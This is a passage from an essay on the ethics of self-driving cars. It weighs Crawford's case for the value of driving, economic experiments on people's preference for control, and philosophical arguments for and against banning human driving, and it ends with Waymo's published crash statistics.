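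The fourth premise also includes a complaint about companies. In *Book Review*, Daramus (2021) reports that Crawford imagines cars that make riders watch commercials or take a detour past a shop. Crawford also recalls the end of the film *Thelma and Louise*, in which the heroines drive off a cliff to escape the police, and adds, "Try that in your Waymo." Most people would be glad to have a suicidal command blocked, but a company that can block it can also block a harmless command that costs the company money.

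Human drivers are not independent either. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* describes how they rely on carmakers, road builders and fuel suppliers, and must follow many rules. Crawford could reply that drivers still decide for themselves when to overtake.

Passivity and company control are separate problems. A law could forbid the commercials and detours while leaving the rider just as passive. The complaint about companies therefore supports regulating them, and only the complaint about passivity supports keeping people driving.

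### Dishwashers and children's poems

In *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars*, Neil Jordan, an editor at the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, concentrates on passengers' passivity. After a crowd burned a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, he went through activists' complaints about congestion, surveillance, safety and access. He argues that better technology, laws or company behaviour could in principle answer all of them, but that even a perfectly safe and well-regulated driverless car would deprive people of the skill of driving.

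Jordan argues that driving differs from washing up because a dishwasher removes a chore, whereas driving is a learned ability that calls for judgement, including negotiating with other road users through social cues. This is his answer to the objection that machines take over tasks all the time without anyone regretting the loss. He doubts that self-driving cars will ever manage such negotiation. Robotaxis now handle busy city streets every day, but his argument does not depend on their failing.

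Another reply is that train passengers do not mind being unable to drive the train. Jordan accepts this but thinks it overlooks that a skill can be worth having even for someone who is not very good at it. If software could write better poems than a primary school child, we would not tell the child to stop writing them.

The comparison explains well why a mediocre driver might still value driving. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because bad driving, unlike a child's bad poem, can hurt people. Software that writes poems also does not stop the child from writing, so the comparison supports keeping the option to drive more than it supports driving on every trip.

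### Handing over the blame

The philosopher Simona Chiodo worries more about responsibility than skill. In *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, Chiodo (2021) starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that autonomous people act on a law they give themselves, which also makes them open to blame. Kant wrote that without autonomy, people would have only the freedom of a turnspit, a device that keeps turning by itself once wound up.

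Chiodo thinks people increasingly call machines autonomous and act like automatic devices themselves, because this lets them say a mistake was not their fault. She saw this on a university committee that used automated systems to assess academics' publications. The systems handled exceptions badly, but she thinks colleagues kept them partly to have something to blame.

Chiodo sees the same pattern in a Waymo safety report. In Waymo's tests of a Level 3 system, people trusted the software too much to monitor the road properly. The company turned to full automation, "allowing passengers to stay passengers". In her view, people had neglected their responsibility and Waymo responded by relieving them of it altogether.

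That is a fair description, but Waymo's decision was sensible because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Chiodo's account of people's motives also fits the committee better than it fits passengers. Someone who takes a robotaxi home after four drinks acts more responsibly than someone who drives home in the same state. The habit of blaming the system is more worrying in a company's staff, who might tell an injured pedestrian that the software made the decision. Chiodo does not deny that self-driving cars may reduce collisions and help older people.

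### Good for the driver, or for everyone?

Jordan mainly claims that driving is good for the driver, as playing the piano is good for a pianist. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm identify a related good, achievement, which people can lose when machines take over their work. They describe this loss as the inverse of the problem of finding someone responsible for what a machine does. A robotaxi passenger, for example, deserves neither blame for a bad lane change nor praise for a good one.

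Crawford goes further and treats driving as practice in virtue. He thinks virtues are practical skills that people must exercise or lose. Driving can exercise attention and self-restraint, but people also practise vices at the wheel. Crawford has had many speeding tickets himself, and he quotes a study of Los Angeles drivers for whom anger was "an infinitely recurring experience". To support his claim, he would need evidence that driving makes people more virtuous outside the car.

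He also claims that driving benefits the public. A democracy depends on citizens who presume that others are competent, and drivers do this whenever they trust a stranger to stay in lane. Public Discourse cites research in which social capital, meaning the trust and shared norms in a community, improved traffic safety. Crawford's claim needs evidence of the reverse effect, that driving produces trust.

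*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes the fear that people will be unable to cope when a technology fails from the fear of losing a skill that is valuable in itself. The first fear is serious for a supervisor who may have to take over the driving, but it largely disappears in a robotaxi, whose passengers never have to drive. Crawford's case against robotaxis therefore has to rest on the value of driving skill in itself.

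### Commuters, cyclists and people who never drive

Crawford admits that most driving is nothing like riding a dirt bike on a trail. Gray accepts that many commuters drive because they have no alternative, and thinks driving asserts people's humanity only "for some people, some of the time". Pauling replies that busy roads give drivers more opportunities to cooperate than empty ones. Crawford could add that commuting is dull partly because modern cars leave drivers so little to do. A commute can therefore have some value, but a tired person who sleeps through one probably hasn't lost much.

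People can also exercise skill in other ways. Crawford concedes that in the years he spent on his Beetle, someone with more cultivated tastes could have learned Chinese. Cycling may be a closer substitute for driving, since cyclists use more of their bodies and have to negotiate with the same strangers. Scientific American reports that about 69% of American car trips are two miles or less, which many people could cycle. Stilgoe, a critical reviewer, complains that Crawford thinks it is fine for people to destroy speed cameras but not for adults to ride bicycles.

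Pauling answers that hardly any other skill is so widely shared. Americans drive for 70 billion hours a year, about 300 per licensed driver, and few of them would spend that time learning Chinese. Crawford expects technology companies to fill the time with entertainment and advertising. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) offers more hope that people who lose technical skills can develop judgement and virtue instead, but warns that they may keep handing over the same narrow skill first. Pauling and Crawford may well be right about what most people would do with the time, but their argument is against wasting it and doesn't apply to someone who gives up driving and takes up the violin.

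People who never drive don't seem to live worse lives either. In an interview after a driverless ride in San Francisco, Crawford (2023) brought up the film *WALL-E*, whose passengers float around with drinks and screens and seem "somehow less than human", though he called this portrayal exaggerated. It doesn't fit Moon, the blind commuter in Phoenix, who finds his way out with a cane when a Waymo leaves him in an alley.

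Research on older people who stop driving does not clearly support Crawford. According to *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, they tend to go out less and have more symptoms of depression. But poor health can cause both the depression and the decision to stop driving. *The Subjective Experiences of Driving Cessation and Life Satisfaction* emphasises the mobility that people lose, which a robotaxi could largely restore.

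Crawford's best reply is that something can be good without everyone needing it. Many deaf people live well without music, but a town that closed its music school would still lose something. This reply supports the claim that driving has value in itself, but it also makes driving one good among many, and some people will reasonably prefer to spend the trip reading.

### The risk to pedestrians

Crawford broke his own ribs on the trail, but a driver can injure other people. According to *Why We Drive*, a mixed review from the Kirk Center, Crawford seems to be writing for fellow car lovers and not for regular cyclists, pedestrians or people without cars.

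Cars kill about 7,500 pedestrians a year in the United States, Scientific American reports. With roughly 230 million licensed drivers, that is one death a year for about every 30,000 drivers. Over 50 years of driving, the average driver therefore has about a 1 in 600 chance of killing a pedestrian. If self-driving cars halved that risk, a person who kept driving for its own sake would add about a 1 in 1,200 chance of killing a pedestrian, though a careful driver would add less.

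Crawford thinks safety is important but objects to "safetyism", the pursuit of safety without limit. Front Porch Republic's *Cultivating the Skills that Freedom Requires in Matthew Crawford’s Why We Drive* quotes him as writing that safety, without other considerations to restrain it, "tends to swallow everything before it". Most people agree with him in practice. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to drive to the beach for a pleasant afternoon, even though the trip endangers strangers.

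But the family going to the beach may have no safer way to get there. Once a safer car can make the same trip, the value of driving itself has to justify the extra risk to pedestrians. Pedestrians get nothing from a driver's pleasure or sense of achievement. They would benefit only if driving makes people better citizens, which is the claim Crawford has the least evidence for. A good that belongs only to the driver cannot justify much risk to others, though a very small risk might still be acceptable, since people impose small risks on each other for pleasure all the time.

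### Losing the chance and choosing to ride

In the same interview, Crawford said he was sure there were occasions when he would want the option of a driverless car. This is consistent with his book. First Things' *A Regime of Machines* quotes his worry about people who stand at one remove from their own actions "not episodically, but as a basic feature of living". That worry doesn't apply to someone who drives to work and takes a robotaxi home from the pub.

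A person who rides everywhere for ten years may lose the skill of driving. If driving is good only for the driver, this is at worst a bad choice for that person, like letting one's French lapse, and it wrongs nobody. If driving also sustains trust between strangers, each person who stops driving weakens that trust, but so slightly that it would be harsh to criticise them for it.

People who want to drive but are no longer able to have a stronger complaint. Crawford fears that driverless cars will tend to become mandatory even if no law requires them. As more people switch to driverless cars, insurers will have fewer human drivers to share the cost of crashes, and cities may give driverless cars priority on scarce road space. The insurance prediction is uncertain, because human drivers surrounded by safer cars might crash less and cost less to insure. But if enough people choose driverless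 cars, others could still lose the option to drive.

People can also gradually lose the chance to drive without any change in the law or the price. The Tesla user who is now uncomfortable taking over is still free to drive, but has less of a real choice. Children who grow up riding in autonomous cars may never learn to drive, and so never choose to give it up.

Crawford's argument is therefore mainly an objection to losing the chance to drive. Under this argument, choosing to ride is wrong only when riding becomes a way of life. A legal right to drive, or closed tracks for enthusiasts, might preserve some of that chance. An emergency steering wheel in a robotaxi would not, because people keep up the skill by driving on ordinary trips.

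## Experiments on what people give up to keep control

Crawford thinks driving has value for its own sake. Economists have tried to measure how much other people would give up to keep control by offering them more money if they hand it to someone else.

### The right to decide

It is hard to measure how much people value control itself, because control usually brings other benefits. A manager may keep a decision because she expects to decide better than her staff. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, dealt with this problem in two steps. In the first, participants playing a boss could choose a project themselves or let a subordinate choose. The project affected both people's earnings. Each boss stated the minimum effort the subordinate had to commit to for her to hand over the decision. At that level, she should have found keeping the decision and handing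 it over equally good.

Each option was then a lottery with known prizes and chances. In the second step, participants valued the same lotteries with no decision attached. Suppose a boss had treated keeping control and delegating as equally good in the first step, but now valued the lottery from keeping control at 100 points and the one from delegating at 115. The right to decide must have been worth 15 points to her. Most participants put a positive value on the right to decide.

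Some of that value may have come from enjoying power over the subordinate, which has little to do with riding in a car. In a cleaner test, people would control only their own earnings.

### Betting on yourself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on whether they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. According to an earlier draft (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), participants first saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer. They had a financial incentive to estimate honestly and did not yet know they would be betting. Later they chose one bet from each of several pairs, with one bet on a question of their own and the other on a question of their partner's. Either bet paid $20 if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong.

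Suppose a participant thinks she has a 40% chance of answering correctly and her partner has a 45% chance. A bet on herself is worth $8 on average (0.40 × $20), and a bet on her partner is worth $9. If she bets on herself, she gives up $1, or 11% of the $9 she could have expected. Overconfidence cannot explain her choice, because by her own estimate her partner is the better bet.

Participants often made choices like this when keeping control cost them little. In the draft, when the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 66% of the time, although by their own estimates this was the better bet only 54% of the time. When the gap was more than 20 points, so that taking the worse bet to keep control would cost over $4, they nearly always took the better bet.

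In the published results, participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of their choices. Given their estimates, they would have done so in 56.4% if they had only wanted to maximise their expected money. With accurate estimates, they would have done so in about 50%, since each question was equally likely to come up on either side. So of the roughly 15 percentage points above 50%, about 6 came from overconfidence and 9 from wanting control. In the draft, the excess is smaller and only about a third of it is attributed to control, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant would sacrifice 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

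Participants differed widely around that average. The draft's more cautious measure covers 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule. Of these, 18 paid for control, 6 paid to avoid it and 45 did neither. Many of the 45 still took control when it was free, betting on themselves whenever the chances were equal. Freundt and Herz also found that people in a large online sample varied considerably in how much they valued choosing for themselves.

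Participants may have bet on themselves because they knew little about their partner, not because they wanted control. To check this, Owens and colleagues told some participants how well their partner had done on a practice quiz and how many earlier participants had answered the question correctly. The average of participants' individual premiums did not fall, but the overall excess of bets on oneself almost disappeared. Owens and colleagues attributed this to a few participants who repeatedly paid to avoid control.

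Pride is another possible explanation. Winning $20 with your own answer feels better than winning it with a stranger's, and it is hard to tell that feeling from a wish for control in a quiz. The difference matters for cars because a driver may take pride in overtaking well, but a passenger is unlikely to take much pride in pressing a stop button.

A doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), examined why people value the right to decide. They tended to want self-determination and, when they stood to lose money, freedom from interference by others. Dislike of paternalism was not a significant motive. Most people who want to decide for themselves therefore do not seem to share Millar's complaint that designers act paternalistically when they fix a car's crash priorities, though the complaint may still be correct.

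### Chosen and imposed risks

Passengers can lose their lives, not just the few dollars at stake in a quiz bet. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident records which risks of death the public accepts. He compared the risks of various activities with their benefits and concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

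Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran Starr's analysis with his own data. Starr had based his line for involuntary risks on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so its place on the graph was arbitrary. Without that point, the accepted involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while the accepted voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the accepted involuntary risk by about 64 and the voluntary risk by about 3.5, which would shrink a thousandfold gap to about 54-fold. At still higher benefits, the curves would cross. Otway and Cohen call any fixed ratio speculative, though they accept that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to whether people tolerate it. They add that Starr properly qualified his figures, but others often cited them without enough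 qualification.

Starr's categories also do not reflect how much control people have. Motor vehicles were one of the other three points on the involuntary line, presumably because many people have no practical alternative to driving, but drivers have a great deal of control over the car. An airline passenger on holiday has chosen the risk but can do nothing about it in the air. Even if Starr's ratio is correct, it is therefore weak evidence of how much people value control over a vehicle.

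Survey researchers can ask about choice and control separately. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, including how voluntary the risk was and how far a person's skill or diligence could prevent death or serious injury. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with a more varied group of Americans. Dread influenced people's judgments of risk more than it had in 1978, and it was more closely linked to risks being involuntary and uncontrollable.

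But participants also found some risks they could control unacceptable. They thought driving would have to be about five to eight times safer to be acceptable, while commercial aviation could be slightly riskier than it was. They even wanted skiing, a standard example of a voluntary risk, to be at least seven times safer. These averages come from only about 75 people, so a few extreme answers could have shifted them. Still, the aviation result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will not accept danger they cannot control. Passengers seem willing to accept such danger when they believe the system is very safe.

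### How safe a self-driving car has to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a ride would have to be before they would take it. Half answered about a ride-hailing company with self-driving cars and half about one with human drivers. In the first survey, of 1,745 people, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

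The same people rated their own driving highly. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated themselves higher also demanded more of the car, which makes sense if they were comparing its driving with their own.

Overestimating one's own driving skill can then be dangerous. Suppose an average driver has a 1 in 600 lifetime chance of dying in a crash but believes she has 66% fewer accidents than average. She would put her own risk at about 1 in 1,800. A self-driving car that halved the average risk to 1 in 1,200 would seem riskier to her than driving herself, so she would refuse it and face twice the danger.

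However, not everyone who claims to be a safer driver than average is wrong. If nine drivers have one crash each in their lives and a tenth has 11, the average is two, and nine out of ten drivers are twice as safe as the average. Because the real average includes drunk drivers, a sober, attentive person is right to want a car that does more than beat it. Shariff and colleagues avoided this problem in a second survey, of 896 people, by asking participants what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Since only half of drivers can be in the safer half, many of these people must have been mistaken, though we can't tell from the survey which ones.

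In the third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether correcting the mistake would change what people demanded. They told about half of the 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. These participants placed themselves lower, ahead of 61% of drivers on average instead of 73%. They also demanded less of a human driver, but not significantly less of a self-driving car. Over the whole study, people wanted the self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for the human.

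The gap between 79% and 68% may come from distrust of software. It cannot come from a wish to steer, because the passenger doesn't steer in either car. Shariff and colleagues cite a review which found that people trust a computer's decisions less when they feel they have less control over them. A passenger can ask a human driver to slow down, so being unable to ask a self-driving car could explain part of the gap. If it does, giving passengers a command to slow the car should reduce how much safety they demand, which would be easy to test.

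These demands may lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But their participants were imagining a service that few had tried, and people who ride in such cars often relax quickly. Enjoyment of driving seems to be a minor obstacle. In a 2017 poll of people reluctant to ride in a self-driving car, 42% mentioned a lack of trust and 30% mentioned safety, but only 9% said they enjoy driving, a reason similar to Crawford's.

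### When people feel in control

If distrust is the main obstacle, it would help to know what makes people feel in control of an automated car. In the study by George and colleagues, 24 drivers had to save a simulated motorcyclist from the software's mistakes. The study also compared two ways of sharing the steering. In one, the driver and the software turned the wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. In the other, the driver took full control by pushing hard enough. After each drive, participants rated their control, their trust and whether the car had understood their intentions.

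Drivers felt less understood the harder they and the software pushed against each other. They felt less in control when the software's goal conflicted with theirs, but gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go helped. So a person can be steering and still not feel in control if the car seems to be working against them.

The participants were young people recruited around a Dutch university, and they were supervising the car with a duty to act. A robotaxi passenger has no such duty and no steering force to feel. But the result fits what blind and low-vision riders told Ma and colleagues: they wanted a say in detours and an explanation when the car braked hard. A stop button that slows the car at once would probably make a passenger feel more in control than one that makes the car silently look for a parking place, even if both cars stopped in the same spot.

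The "illusion of control," a term coined by the psychologist Ellen Langer, is the false belief that one can influence an outcome. Owens and colleagues distinguish this from a preference for control, because a person can want control while knowing it will not improve the outcome. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by asking passengers only whether they want a stop button.

### Do these preferences deserve weight?

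One view is that when people want something for its own sake, others have a reason to respect it. The participant who gave up $1 to bet on herself did so with her own estimate of the odds in mind, and she harmed nobody. Telling her she should have taken the extra money would be like telling someone not to pay for a window seat. Owens and colleagues similarly argue that losing money through a false belief clearly makes a person worse off, but it is much less clear that spending the same amount on control does.

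This view doesn't fully support Crawford's position, because people can want something for its own sake without its being valuable in itself. Some participants also paid to avoid control. If the reason to give people control is to respect their wishes, that is also a reason to let those who don't want it do without it.

The opposing view is that a preference for control deserves little weight if it depends on overestimating one's own driving. If someone refuses a safer car because she wrongly thinks she drives better, she is trying to be safe, and respecting her refusal would defeat that aim. A reasonable test is whether she would still want control after learning the facts.

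Much of the drivers' demand for safety probably fails this test. Participants demanded less of a human driver after learning that people tend to overrate themselves, which suggests that their original demand came partly from overrating themselves. The share of bets that people placed on themselves out of overconfidence also fails the test.

Overconfidence does not explain the remaining control premium, because participants paid it even by their own inflated estimates. But it can lead people to pay more for control than they realize. If the participant who gave herself a 40% chance really had a 35% chance, betting on herself cost her $2, not the $1 she expected. She did want control, but she had not agreed to pay that much for it. Overconfidence also does not explain the value that Bartling and colleagues' participants put on the right to decide, because the lotteries had known chances and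 participants could not overrate their skill.

The distinction between chosen and imposed risks rests on consent, so it does not depend on an illusion of skill either. A skier may know exactly how dangerous skiing is and still object to a neighbour who exposes her to a much smaller danger without asking. The distinction is therefore sound even though Starr's ratio is unreliable, and it protects cyclists and pedestrians at least as much as passengers.

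The extra safety people demand of self-driving cars is the hardest finding to judge. The demand persisted after participants lowered their opinion of their own driving, so it does not seem to depend on people overrating themselves. It could still depend on another mistake, such as an exaggerated fear of computers. But there are good reasons to expect more of a company's software than of one driver, since a single fault can affect thousands of cars and the passenger may have nobody to speak to. The surveys did not include a question about people's reasons, so they cannot show how many had these in mind.

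Even the preferences that survive may be too weak to outweigh a large gain in safety. If people gave up safety for control at the same rate as Owens and colleagues' participants gave up money, they might accept up to 15% more risk to drive themselves. They might then refuse a car that was 10% safer than they were, but not one that was 50% safer, since refusing it would double their risk. However, people may treat risks to their lives differently from $20 bets.

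Passengers would have to give up much less to keep a stop button than to keep the whole job of driving. Researchers could adapt Owens and colleagues' method to measure how much passengers would pay for the button. A company could tell passengers how often the button had helped and how often people had misused it, ask what difference they expected it to make to their own trip, and then offer the same ride at a slightly lower fare without it. Passengers who expected no benefit and still paid for the button would want it for its own sake. That preference would deserve some weight, as long as their use of the button did not endanger the car behind.

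## The proposal to ban human driving

Several philosophers think the law should eventually stop people from driving on public roads once safer autonomous cars are available, because those who keep driving endanger pedestrians and other motorists. This risk to others is absent when people pay to keep control in an experiment, since they lose only their own money.

### Why a sober driver might be like a drunk one

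Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars put other people at less risk than human drivers do, they say, human driving should be illegal, because a human driver would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". If a company sold driving software that crashed cars as often as people do when much better software was available, regulators would want it off the road, and on this view a human driver deserves no more leniency.

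Sparrow and Howard think people arguably have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to risk other people's lives without their consent. They admit that ordinary driving seems to contradict this, since every driver endangers strangers and the law allows it. They answer that the public resents any risk beyond what people need to take to get around, which is why drink-driving laws are so popular. Driverless cars would make much of the risk of sober driving unnecessary too.

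Sober driving resembles drunk driving more in its danger than in its blameworthiness. A drunk driver has made himself worse at driving, whereas a sober driver may be doing her best. The state could have equally good reason to stop both from driving and still punish the drunk driver more severely.

A more serious difficulty is that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard discuss this as a problem for the careful driver's own safety. A utilitarian would introduce the cars as soon as they reduced total deaths, while a follower of Kant might wait until they were safer than even the best driver. Sparrow and Howard expect the cars to meet both standards quickly, and think governments should reason as utilitarians about public health anyway.

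The case for a ban is weaker if a careful driver puts pedestrians at no more risk than the software does, because banning her from driving wouldn't make them safer. The state could reply that it needs one rule for everybody, as with the alcohol limit, because it can't tell careful drivers from reckless ones. That reply becomes less convincing as cars and insurers record how each person drives.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to create pressure for a ban. Someone hurt by a driver who had switched off a safer self-driving system could sue the driver for negligence or the manufacturer for offering manual control. They don't expect governments to outlaw all human driving at once, because the average American car is more than 11 years old and many owners are attached to theirs. They think a law is more likely to require new cars to drive themselves, with no manual option, or to forbid people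 to manually drive a car that can drive itself.

### When driving would become wrong

Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, think Sparrow and Howard give little argument for their conclusion, and try to argue for it themselves. Their argument applies only if self-driving cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well and put others at less risk.

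Their argument relies on the principle that if one way of doing something puts other people at significantly more risk of injury or death than another, a person must use the safer way when it works about as well, even if it is somewhat more burdensome. They think this principle best explains why drink-driving is wrong. Someone who has been drinking can still get home, but has to accept the inconvenience of finding a sober driver or waiting. Once the four conditions hold, a person who insists on driving refuses an even smaller inconvenience than the drinker does.

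One obvious objection is that, on this principle, anyone who drives when they could take a bus is already acting wrongly. Bhargava and Berkey reply that public transport is often slower, more crowded and less flexible, so it does not serve the same purposes equally well. Their reply is reasonable for someone who lives two miles from a bus stop, but much less so for a commuter with a frequent tram outside the door. That commuter may already be acting wrongly by driving, a possibility Bhargava and Berkey leave open.

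They also accept that some people would lose the pleasure of driving, but they consider this a modest loss, like the drinker's lost pleasure, and note that people could still drive on racetracks. Crawford would object that driving is a skill worth having, and not only for pleasure. If he is right, a self-driving car does not serve all of a driver's purposes, and the third condition may never hold for people who care about the skill. But it would still hold for the many who drive only to get somewhere.

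The cost condition applies to each person separately. Someone who owns a reliable old car may save a lot by continuing to drive it, and paying 25% more for a ride may be a modest cost for a rich person but not for a poor one. The duty to stop driving would therefore apply to wealthy people first.

These conditions are a long way off. Bhargava and Berkey use "self-driving cars" to mean Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere a person can. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and all their driverless miles so far total less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year.

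### Is a driverless car like a vaccine?

Even if driving became wrong, it would not follow that the state should forbid it. Bhargava and Berkey support the further step to a ban by comparing self-driving cars to vaccines. People who refuse a vaccine may infect others, and for very contagious diseases more than 90% of the population has to be vaccinated to protect those who can't be. Self-driving cars may also protect people better as more of them share the road, because they could coordinate with each other.

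Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that self-driving cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Each of the first ten percentage points would therefore save about 110 lives a year, while each point between 50% and 90% would save about 300. If the estimates are right, persuading reluctant drivers to switch would save more lives than persuading enthusiasts. But the estimates are projections, and much of the extra benefit depends on cars from rival companies communicating with each other.

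Bhargava and Berkey think a ban on ordinary cars would be even easier to justify than compulsory vaccination. The ban would not require anyone to have an injection or to exchange one kind of risk for another, since passengers would still face the risk of a crash, but a smaller one than drivers face.

They are right about the needle, but the risks are not quite the same. When Slade's Waymo drove into a closed lane, he was in the back seat and could not brake as a driver could have. A robotaxi passenger also depends on the company for every trip, whereas a vaccine works without further help from its manufacturer. When Waymo suspended freeway rides in November, its customers could still drive themselves. After a ban on human driving, a similar suspension could leave a whole city unable to use its freeways.

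Bhargava and Berkey would ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars for public roads, but let people who could not yet afford a replacement keep driving. While self-driving cars were still more expensive, governments could subsidise them, tax ordinary cars or buy old ones back. This would be much fairer than an immediate ban on human driving, but it would delay many of the benefits.

### Is there a right to drive?

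*Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (Müller and Gogoll, 2020) argues for banning manually driven cars from regular traffic once self-driving cars are significantly safer. Müller and Gogoll, who also want a single mandatory crash setting, think the danger of driving is large enough to matter morally and that people won't accept it without some compensation. The obvious compensation today is that almost everyone benefits from motor travel. If self-driving cars offered the same travel with less danger, drivers would be exposing pedestrians to extra risk and giving them nothing in return.

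Müller and Gogoll also look for a way to reconcile the ban with many people's fondness for driving. A town could, for example, reserve a scenic road on Sunday mornings for people who want to drive. Everyone on the road would then have agreed to the danger. This would be a poor substitute for someone who values being able to decide, on the way home from work, to take the long road by the river, but it seems a fair compromise if the gain in safety is large.

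A right to drive would be a much stronger obstacle to a ban. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) tries to derive one from less controversial rights, such as freedom of movement, and concludes that the attempt fails. Freedom of movement protects a person's ability to get from one place to another, which a passenger in a self-driving car still has.

The derivation of a right to drive from freedom of movement looks stronger where autonomous cars are unavailable. Suppose a woman lives on a mountain road that no company has mapped, or a company closes her account after a fare dispute. If the law also forbids her to drive, it restricts her movement. A right to be carried wherever she may lawfully go would also solve her problem, but until somebody guarantees that, she has a good claim to be allowed to drive.

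Kranak has more success when he looks at consequences. He considers the harm drivers do to themselves and to others, and finds enough reason to recognise a right to drive. But the harm to others limits this right to non-public roads, so a ban on driving on public roads would not violate the right he defends.

The endurance driver Alex Roy founded the Human Driving Association, a campaign group. In The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*, he calls driving "a privilege, not a right", yet demands a constitutional amendment to create a right to drive. The two positions are compatible if he means that no such right exists yet. He also wants a steering wheel in every car, stricter licensing with regular retests, and cars that work without a network connection.

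Roy's manifesto claims there is little evidence that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, which was fair when he wrote it but is now out of date. His better argument distinguishes two kinds of automation. "Series" automation takes turns with the driver, who may stop paying attention, as Vasquez did. "Parallel" automation leaves the person driving but steps in to prevent a crash. If parallel automation worked well enough, people could keep driving without putting others at extra risk, and there would be no reason to ban human driving. Otherwise, Roy's own first principle would count against him, because he defends freedom of movement only by means that don't infringe on other people's safety.

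### An argument from Mill

John Stuart Mill thought that the state may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. On a common reading, "harm" means violating somebody's rights. Opponents of a ban can therefore argue that driving oneself violates nobody's rights, so the state may not forbid it, even if riding in an autonomous vehicle would be the better choice.

Supporters of a ban will answer that people have a right not to face unnecessary risk. But this right must have limits. A jogger who could have used a treadmill at home might knock over an old man on the pavement, yet few people think that jogging violates the old man's rights. Opponents conclude that the right covers only significant risks, and they compare commuting by car with driving for fun.

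Suppose an ordinary drive poses 100 units of risk to other people, and the same trip in a driverless car poses 20. Driving to work instead of riding in a driverless car adds 80 units. A Sunday drive of the same length adds 100, because the alternative is staying at home. If the Sunday drive violates nobody's rights, then driving to work cannot violate them either, since it adds less risk.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the amount of added risk is all that matters. Suppose somebody slightly over the alcohol limit poses a danger of 150. Drinking has added only 50, half as much as the Sunday drive, but nearly everyone thinks the state may forbid driving in that condition. What a person would have to give up to avoid the risk also seems to matter. The Sunday driver would have to give up the whole outing, whereas the drinker could get home another way. A commuter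 who could ride to work in a driverless car is more like the drinker, unless driving is part of the point of the trip.

Opponents could reply that drink-driving is usually far more dangerous than this. That is true of very drunk drivers, but it would not justify a limit that also covers people who are only slightly impaired. Bhargava and Berkey respond to the Sunday drive differently, accepting that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often already wrong. Many people would find that hard to believe, but supporters of a ban do not need to accept it if the burden of avoiding a risk also matters.

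Under Mill's principle, therefore, a ban on human driving could be justified only by the danger to others, not by the drivers' own good.

### How safe driverless cars are

The best evidence on that danger comes from Waymo, which publishes its crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. Waymo counts anyone hurt in the crash, whether or not they were in its car. Seven of the crashes injured pedestrians, whereas human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the same distance.

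An outside study reached a similar result on fewer miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report very minor bumps that people seldom mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Waymo's rate of crashes that met this standard was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

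The study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. It also has little evidence about the people a ban is meant to protect. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the study, only one involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. The cyclist rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, but with so few cases the true rate could be much lower or higher. Waymo's longer record, with 86% fewer crashes injuring cyclists, is more reassuring but comes from the company.

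Both comparisons leave out freeways, where California has barred Waymo's driverless cars. The cars also drove in cities without much snow, and nearly half of the crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

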